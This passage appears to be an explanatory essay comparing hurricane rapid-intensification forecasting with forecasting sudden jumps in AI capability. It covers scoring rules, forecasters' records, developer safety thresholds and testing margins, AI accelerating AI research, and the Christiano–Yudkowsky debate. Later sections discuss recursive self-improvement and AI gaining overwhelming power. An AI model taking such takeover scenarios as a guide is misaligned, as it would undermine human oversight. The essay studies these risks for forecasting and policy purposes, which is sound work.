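The government's target of 10 knots for two-day Atlantic intensity forecasts is still based on average error. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the 2025 result of 13.7 knots mainly to that year's 23 episodes of rapid intensification, which accounted for about 10% of forecasts. If the average error in such cases were 30 knots, forecasters would need to average about 7.8 knots in all the others to meet the target. The agency could therefore miss its target despite forecasting dangerous storms unusually well, or meet it because few of them formed. Separate targets for the hit rate and false alarm ratio, like those of the ten-year improvement project, would be a better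 test of forecasts of rapid intensification.

### Scoring probabilities

Hits and misses require a yes or a no, so they can't distinguish a 30% forecast from a 45% one if neither counts as a yes. The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probability they actually believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

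In the earlier example of 1,000 forecasts, rapid intensification followed 40% of the 100 forecasts made in favourable conditions and 1.1% of the other 900. A forecaster who gave those two probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.0475 for one who always gave the overall rate of 5%. By the skill formula from the introduction, that is a skill of about 29%.

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The National Hurricane Center checks this for its forecasts of whether areas of disturbed weather will become tropical cyclones. Forecasters assign each area a chance in steps of 10%, and they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, though areas given a 70% to 90% chance developed slightly more often than forecast. In the seven-day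 forecasts, areas given a 10% to 30% chance developed more often than forecast.

A useful forecast needs more than good calibration. Always forecasting the long-run average is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell a dangerous case from a safe one.

The Brier score also does little to distinguish between very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although their forecasts differed tenfold. The logarithmic score, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. The same formula is used to measure a language model's loss.

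Calibration is especially hard to check for AI jumps because there are so few of them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a jump in each six-month period and another gives 20%. Five years without a jump would have a 35% chance under the first forecast and an 11% chance under the second, so such a run would favour the lower estimate by only about three to one. In the meantime, forecasters can build a longer record by giving probabilities for many individual abilities.

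### How well have AI forecasters done?

One of the best records comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in past forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results for the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

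AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so these errors don't show that they were too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually removed.

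Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. As with average error, a tournament made up mostly of such questions rewards people who predict no change. The rules' success is a good reason to use trends as a baseline, but weak evidence that trends can predict jumps.

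A later group did much better at forecasting AI benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Value around the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
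| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

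The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks because much of that year's rise had already happened. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organizers later added its results to the information they gave participants. The survey therefore tested how well people could forecast progress after that jump, not whether they could have predicted the jump itself.

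Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some participants judged the test to be hard but didn't extrapolate from the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that suggested their models were dangerous. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion, which was still far too low.

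The same survey asked participants to forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened, giving those forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, but they directly concerned the safety thresholds that developers use. On the third question, many people doubted that models could develop truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give meaningful help to non-experts, which turned out to be wrong.

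Forecasts from people who expected very fast progress have often been too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the group's own scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. For SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Progress on time horizons was 66% as fast as in the group's original graph, which contained an error, but 104% as fast as in a central projection from its model.

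Anthropic's leaders made similarly bold forecasts. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, judges that this didn't come true, though it calls the situation somewhat complicated. In March 2025 Anthropic also told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood's analysis gave this about a 6% chance and proposed July 2027 as the date by which a failure would be clear, so the forecast still has some months left to come true.

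The same sceptical analysis underestimated progress on time horizons. Redwood Research extended METR's trend and expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR reported that Mythos Preview could complete 3-hour-6-minute tasks 80% of the time.

That result also exceeded an expert panel's median forecast for the end of the year before the survey had closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The best measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when it opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR published the Mythos Preview result on 8 May. The model already existed when the survey opened, so participants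 didn't know how capable existing models were, let alone future ones.

METR's own staff expected faster progress. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, when the best 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen of them gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Reaching 16 hours would take about two and a half doublings in a year, much faster than the 207-day trend. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still have a comparable measure to report, because it had too few long tasks. That doubt was justified, because METR's estimates are reliable only up to 16 hours, so nobody can properly score the 32-hour forecast.

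### Did anyone predict the mathematics results?

Several groups had given odds on AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several programs the next day.

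| Who gave the odds | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one by 2030 | 20.4% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | Same question | 20.5% |
| Dan Mayland, one superforecaster | Same question | 40% |
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | AI working independently solves one before 2030 | 26.5% |

The first three estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The last comes from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters and a median date of December 2035.

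A 20% forecast can be sound even if the event happens. If the panel's question resolves as yes, the median forecasts will have a Brier score of about 0.63 and Mayland's will have 0.36. Mayland's estimate was higher mainly because he gave weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

The resolution rules could change these scores. For the panel's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it can do no sooner than two years after publication. Mayland noticed this and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He will almost certainly score well on that question, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. His 2% would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance that AI would be able to solve one by then.

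The Metaculus question has different conditions. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Alpöge guided the model, so the Riemann proof might not count. Another question on the site, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), asked only whether AI would solve the next problem. In November 2025 the estimate was 38%.

Low estimates were sometimes right. In late 2024, 73 people answered *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa about the period before July 2025. Their median estimate was 1%, and no AI system had solved one by then.

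The Riemann proof surprised people who had already seen AI solve hundreds of problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls it a huge surprise even after OpenAI's mass release of results in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Yudkowsky doesn't name the forecast. None of the questions above was about how many famous problems AI would solve, so they give no odds for the wave of results as a whole. Forecasters had considered a single breakthrough fairly unlikely, and they may not have thought to ask about dozens within six months.

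### When a small chance is enough to act

A forecast can be useful even if the event it warns of is unlikely. Suppose protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the event happens. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, so acting is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

*L* includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If closing a port early costs $2 million and would avoid $20 million of damage in a rapidly strengthening storm, the port should close whenever the chance of such a storm is above 10%. The statistical estimate for Otis was 25%, which would have justified closing the port.

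People with different costs should respond differently to the same forecast. The table uses the earlier 1,000 forecasts, which give a 40% chance in favourable conditions and a 1.1% chance otherwise. Protection costs 1 unit, and the totals include both protection and unprevented losses.

| Avoidable loss | Never act | Act in favourable conditions | Always act | Acting is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
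| 2 units | **100** | 120 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 units | **500** | 200 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 units | 5,000 | 1,100 | **1,000** | 1% |

Bold figures show the lowest cost for someone who has no forecast and must either always act or never act. For the person with 10 units at stake, the forecast cuts that cost from 500 to 200, even though 60% of the alarms are false. It doesn't help the other two, because even a 40% chance is too low to justify acting with 2 units at stake, and even a 1.1% chance is high enough with 100. Publishing a probability rather than only a yes or a no lets each person apply their own threshold instead of the forecaster's.

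Storm alerts also separate cheap preparations from expensive ones. The National Hurricane Center issues a watch, meaning that dangerous conditions are possible, about 48 hours before it anticipates tropical-storm-force winds or a storm surge. It issues a warning, meaning that it expects those conditions, about 36 hours before. Checking generators and planning a route cost little, so they make sense even when the probability is low. Evacuating a city costs far more, but it takes time, so officials can't wait until they are certain. Forecasters predicted almost three days ahead that Melissa would hit Jamaica as a category 5 storm, which left time for both stages. With Otis, they first predicted a major hurricane nine hours before landfall, too late for many preparations.

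### Thresholds and margins for AI models

AI developers have their own versions of these alerts. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated several kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic uses numbered AI Safety Levels that require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI has raised its rating for biological capability to high, and Anthropic has raised its own to level 3.

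A threshold works only if someone tests the model before it goes far past that threshold. The early frameworks set different testing intervals, based partly on effective compute. This measure counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. OpenAI's 2023 version called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first version, also from 2023, required them after every fourfold increase and every three months. In its 2024 version, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic also set a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase, larger than its testing interval, so that training could safely continue during the tests. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

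Such margins suit steady progress better than jumps. A new training method can improve a model without much extra computing power, and a company may not know how much effective compute the method adds until it tests the model.

Mythos Preview's lead over the trend gives a rough idea of the margin below a threshold that a jump would require. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so a company that tests every three months and expects only steady progress would need a margin of at least 3.4 points. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend, and allowing for another jump of that size would raise the margin to 9.2 points. Safeguards would then have to be ready about eight months before the trend line reached the threshold, instead of three. If they took six months to build, work would have to start 14 months before. For a real threshold in cybersecurity or biology,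 a company would need to do a similar calculation with a measure of that ability.

Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to Mythos Preview shows how a developer can act without settling whether a model is a jump. Estimates of the model's lead in cybersecurity ranged from about three weeks to seven months. The harm a model could do depends on its abilities, whether or not they arrived on schedule, but the size of the lead affects how much time defenders have had to prepare. By restricting access and paying for partners to search for flaws, Anthropic gave some defenders extra time. The flaws the partners found were worth fixing even if the lead was small, so part of the benefit didn't depend on the model being a jump.

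The restriction was a response to an existing model, so it didn't require a forecast. Safeguards take longer to build, so work on them has to begin earlier, when the evidence is weaker. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method gave the equivalent of 6 to 13 months' warning in its successful tests. That might be enough for some safeguards, but their experiments didn't cover abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

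When a false alarm leads a developer to hold back a harmless model, customers lose a useful tool and defenders may lose a chance to use it to find flaws. Repeated false alarms can also make people less willing to respond. Suppose responding to an alarm costs $2 million and would normally prevent a $20 million loss, but after several false alarms only half the people respond. If the cost stays the same, the avoidable loss falls to $10 million and the probability needed to justify acting rises from 10% to 20%. These harms are a reason to begin with cheap, reversible steps. A company can end a restricted release after a few weeks, but it can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

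Applying the rule also requires an estimate of the avoidable loss, which is very uncertain for AI. Suppose a two-month delay costs $100 million and the harm it might prevent is anywhere from $1 billion to $50 billion. The threshold lies between 0.2% and 10%. A 30% chance of that harm would justify the delay anywhere in this range, while a 0.1% chance would not justify it even at $50 billion. If the chance is 5%, the decision depends more on the estimate of harm than on a better forecast.

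The probability that justifies a delay also depends on who would bear the loss. If the harm would be $5 billion, a delay costing $100 million is worthwhile for society at any probability above 2%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm and all the cost of the delay, its own threshold would be 20%. Given the same 10% forecast, releasing the model could be in the company's interest even though waiting would be better for everyone else.

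## Where AI development differs from a storm

An AI company that delays training changes what forecasters were trying to predict, whereas closing a port does not affect the storm. AI forecasters also have few past cases to study, nobody can calculate an upper limit on AI capability, and AI can speed up its own development. Each difference weakens a particular lesson from hurricane forecasting.

### One short history

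Trabing and Bell's thirty-year record contains 7,565 day-ahead Atlantic forecasts, about 250 a year. Many cover overlapping periods, but every season adds new storms. The physics stays the same, so a storm from 1995 is still good evidence about one in 2026.

Forecasters have only one history of AI to learn from, and developers keep changing how they make models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses only 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. About half were not specially trained to reason in writing, so they may be a poor guide to the rest.

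This mainly weakens the lesson that forecasters should check their probabilities against a long record. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 30% chance. The share that happens will typically differ from 30% by about 5 percentage points through luck alone. With five events, the typical difference is about 20 points, so almost any result would be consistent with both good and bad forecasts.

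The units for measuring AI progress are also less stable. A knot is always the same speed, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of a time horizon are not equal gains. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who counts doublings could therefore mistake fast progress through the easier range for a jump in capability.

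The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their absolute values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

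### No known ceiling

DeMaria's growth equation for storms needs an upper limit on wind speed, which meteorologists can estimate from sea temperature before the storm arrives. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, so forecasters have to guess the limit from the shape of the capability curve, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth.

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted an S-shaped curve at least as well as an exponential:

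time horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(rate × release date + constant)))

The inflection point is the date at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Kwa and colleagues had put it far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. This kind of curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The record horizon was then about two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four hours.

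The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show that levelling off was plausible and that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

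Their second model gives a reason for expecting a slowdown. It treats a model's time horizon as the product of two technologies:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They also proved that a product of several such curves, with inflection points spread over time, keeps rising until the last technology levels off. On this view, progress stays exponential only if researchers keep finding new technologies to replace those that have leveled off.

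In the simplified model used for the proof, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because fewer and fewer of the technologies are still improving. But the growth rate of time horizons rose after 2024. The full model can produce a speed-up when reasoning first appears, but it can't predict when the next such technology will arrive.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential must eventually level off, but points out that forecasters often expect this to happen right around the time they make the forecast. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. Both trends continued for years. He accepts that some trends do level off, as the airspeed record did after rising through several generations of engine.

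Alexander thinks the best way to predict a bend is to understand the process, as an epidemiologist can by estimating how many people are still susceptible. For someone with no such understanding, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form:

chance of lasting *s* more years = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

Here *t* is the trend's age. If we date rapid AI progress from 2019, the trend is seven years old, with a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

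The result depends heavily on the starting date. The faster trend that began in 2024 is about two years old, so the same rule gives it a 50% chance of changing within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether the change will be a slowdown or a further acceleration. Alexander's examples are good evidence that people predict changes in a trend too early, but he chose them to make that point, so they can't show how often such predictions fail.

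The 2026 data count strongly against the four-hour ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper, with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end was above the ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That result comes from METR's updated tests, which include much longer tasks than the old ones, whose estimates became unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new tests.

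The table starts from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and extends two trends to 20 November 2026. The third row shows the ceiling implied by the S-shaped curve.

| Forecast | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 11 hours |
| Tenfold growth each year | 44 hours |
| S-shaped curve | At most about 4 hours |
| METR's updated result | About a working week |

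The older exponential was also much too low. The best forecast was the tenfold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* reported early in 2026. It forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow so much faster than other uses of computing. This is the kind of reason Alexander asks for, but growth had not slowed by November.

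Ge and colleagues' second model has not failed as clearly. It gave about the same forecast as METR's old exponential until July 2026, so it was too low, but it mainly predicted that progress would level off after that. There are only a few months of data so far to test that prediction.

Progress may also be slower on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with measurements of real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than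 the extrapolation implied. This is good evidence against applying "a working week" to ordinary research, but four months of slower growth don't show that a ceiling is near.

Overall AI capability has no known ceiling, so forecasters can't use its distance from a limit to predict a sudden jump, as they can with a hurricane. They can still do this for a single benchmark, whose maximum score they know roughly.

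### Developers can respond to a forecast

A hurricane forecast can save lives without changing the storm. If officials evacuate a city, the wind still arrives, and the National Hurricane Center can compare it with the forecast. A warning about AI, however, may lead developers to slow down. The predicted jump may then never happen, and a good forecast will look like a false alarm.

Some forecasters are openly trying to cause such a response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they called for such a slowdown. Developers are discussing it too. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which sets out what Amodei wants from AI legislation and steps that Anthropic has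 taken.

Forecasters can state what they assume about developers' choices. Suppose a jump has a one in three chance if nobody slows down, and there is a 40% chance that developers will slow down enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 20%. Both numbers are useful, but someone deciding whether to slow down needs the one in three figure. That figure is harder to score, because if developers do slow down, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

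Predicting a jump in AI capability could also make it more likely. A company may train its next model on a skill that forecasters expect to become valuable, or speed up because it expects a rival to leap ahead. Nobody appears to have measured how large these effects are. They would make counting hits and misses a less reliable way to score AI forecasts than storm forecasts, which don't affect the storm.

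### AI that speeds up AI research

A storm's potential intensity limits the feedback that strengthens it. AI development also has a feedback, in which better models help researchers build better models, but this one has no known limit.

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of an informal staff poll on how much AI raised their productivity. The 130 people who chose to respond reported a gain of about fourfold. Anthropic warned that quick answers to this question were unlikely to be reliable. Respondents also had to choose from fixed options, and an example in the question may have influenced their answers.

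Even if the fourfold figure for productivity is right, AI progress was not necessarily four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise about fortyfold to double the overall rate of progress, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

A simple calculation shows how they could differ so much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better software. Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If AI speeds up only the labour, then roughly:

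overall speed = (1 − *s*) + *s* × (labour speed)^*a*

Here *s* is the share of past progress that came from software, and *a* is the weight of labour compared with experiments. In the table, *s* is assumed to be two thirds.

| Weight of labour, *a* | Labour 4 times as fast | 12 times | 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

A weight of 0.25 reproduces Anthropic's estimate, and a weight of 0.5 comes close to Greenblatt's. Their disagreement could therefore be about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows researchers.

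By autumn there was better evidence about the overall rate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

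Anthropic's September system card described Mythos Preview as a single step that left the slope unchanged, and the public models fit that account. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. So there may have been both a step and a lasting acceleration, as Epoch AI found for 2024.

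The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff were by then reporting a twelvefold productivity gain, which in the table makes progress 1.6 or 2.6 times as fast, depending on the weight. The 1.7 is closer to the figure for the lower weight, but staff may also overstate their gains. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the same speed requires more and more labour.

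Specialist forecasters had expected less. Lifland and colleagues also estimated the speed-up from AI at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the overall rate because of AI. The company has told investors that it may do so very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

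Feedback makes the recent trend a less reliable baseline, because AI models can change the rate of AI progress. It also leaves less time to prepare. If progress runs twice as fast as a company expected, the safeguards it expected to need in a year must be ready in six months. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This assumes that no shortage of computing power or good ideas slows the process, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether either would.

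### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth and sudden progress

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether such feedback would produce a visible acceleration or a sudden break. Christiano expects AI to improve continuously, though possibly very fast. Yudkowsky expects sharper breaks, with little effect on the wider world until shortly before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

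Christiano's main argument, made in 2018, is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. Because developers are trying to make AI useful, they will put the weaker system to work, and it will already transform the economy. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so people would have an unmistakable warning.

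Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. His best example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological machinery but no space programme. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, whereas AI developers aim for usefulness, and that features engineers deliberately improve tend to change gradually. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability, whatever the designer's aim.

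He also compares AI to the first nuclear reactor. An almost critical version existed an hour before the critical one, but knowing this would not have helped anyone waiting to see a modest amount of power first. The arithmetic of a chain reaction supports both sides. If each fission causes 0.9 more on average, one starting fission leads to a total of 10. At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1.01 the reaction can keep growing. A physicist who measured the totals would see the threshold coming, as Christiano's view implies, while someone who watched only for useful power would see almost nothing until the end. METR's assessment is an attempt to make a measurement like the physicist's for AI research.

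Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions to test, because both expect most trends to continue in the short run. Christiano gives each trend a higher chance of staying smooth, so they would need many questions to tell their views apart. In an example Christiano worked through, he gives eight surprising events a 4% chance each and Yudkowsky gives them 12% each. If none happens, the evidence favours Christiano by only about two to one, and if exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by about 1.6 to one.

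Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one question to forecast, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano's final estimate was 8%, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. A commenter on *imo challenge bet with eliezer* thought OpenAI's result did not yet meet the formal terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. If the result counts, it favours his forecast over Christiano's by about two to one, the ratio of their estimates. Christiano had planned to forecast such progress by drawing nearly straight lines through early test scores, while Yudkowsky had suspected that a new method might suddenly make the problem easier.

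General measures in 2025 looked more like what Christiano expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August. Instead, the time horizon's doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, without any very large jump. The acceleration at Anthropic also fits Christiano's view fairly well, since AI that was far from replacing researchers was already speeding up their work. His economic prediction remains untested, because world output is growing much more slowly than 19% a year.

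The 2026 events that best fit Yudkowsky's view are abrupt effects from fairly smooth inputs. AI solved dozens of famous mathematical problems within months, while general indexes showed no comparable jump. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state in Mythos Preview. Estimates of that model's lead in cybersecurity range from three weeks to seven months, so it is weaker evidence of a break than the mathematics. Neither case is the kind of break that most concerns Yudkowsky, in which AI goes from modest influence to overwhelming power.

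People who expect AI to progress smoothly can now also expect it to progress quickly. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. He wants them to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Gradual progress helps people prepare only if it is slow enough for them to act on what they see.

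Patel (2026) reports a newer disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass all human experts through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Unless developers slow down, AI progress in 2027 should separate their forecasts much better than the Olympiad separated Christiano's from Yudkowsky's.
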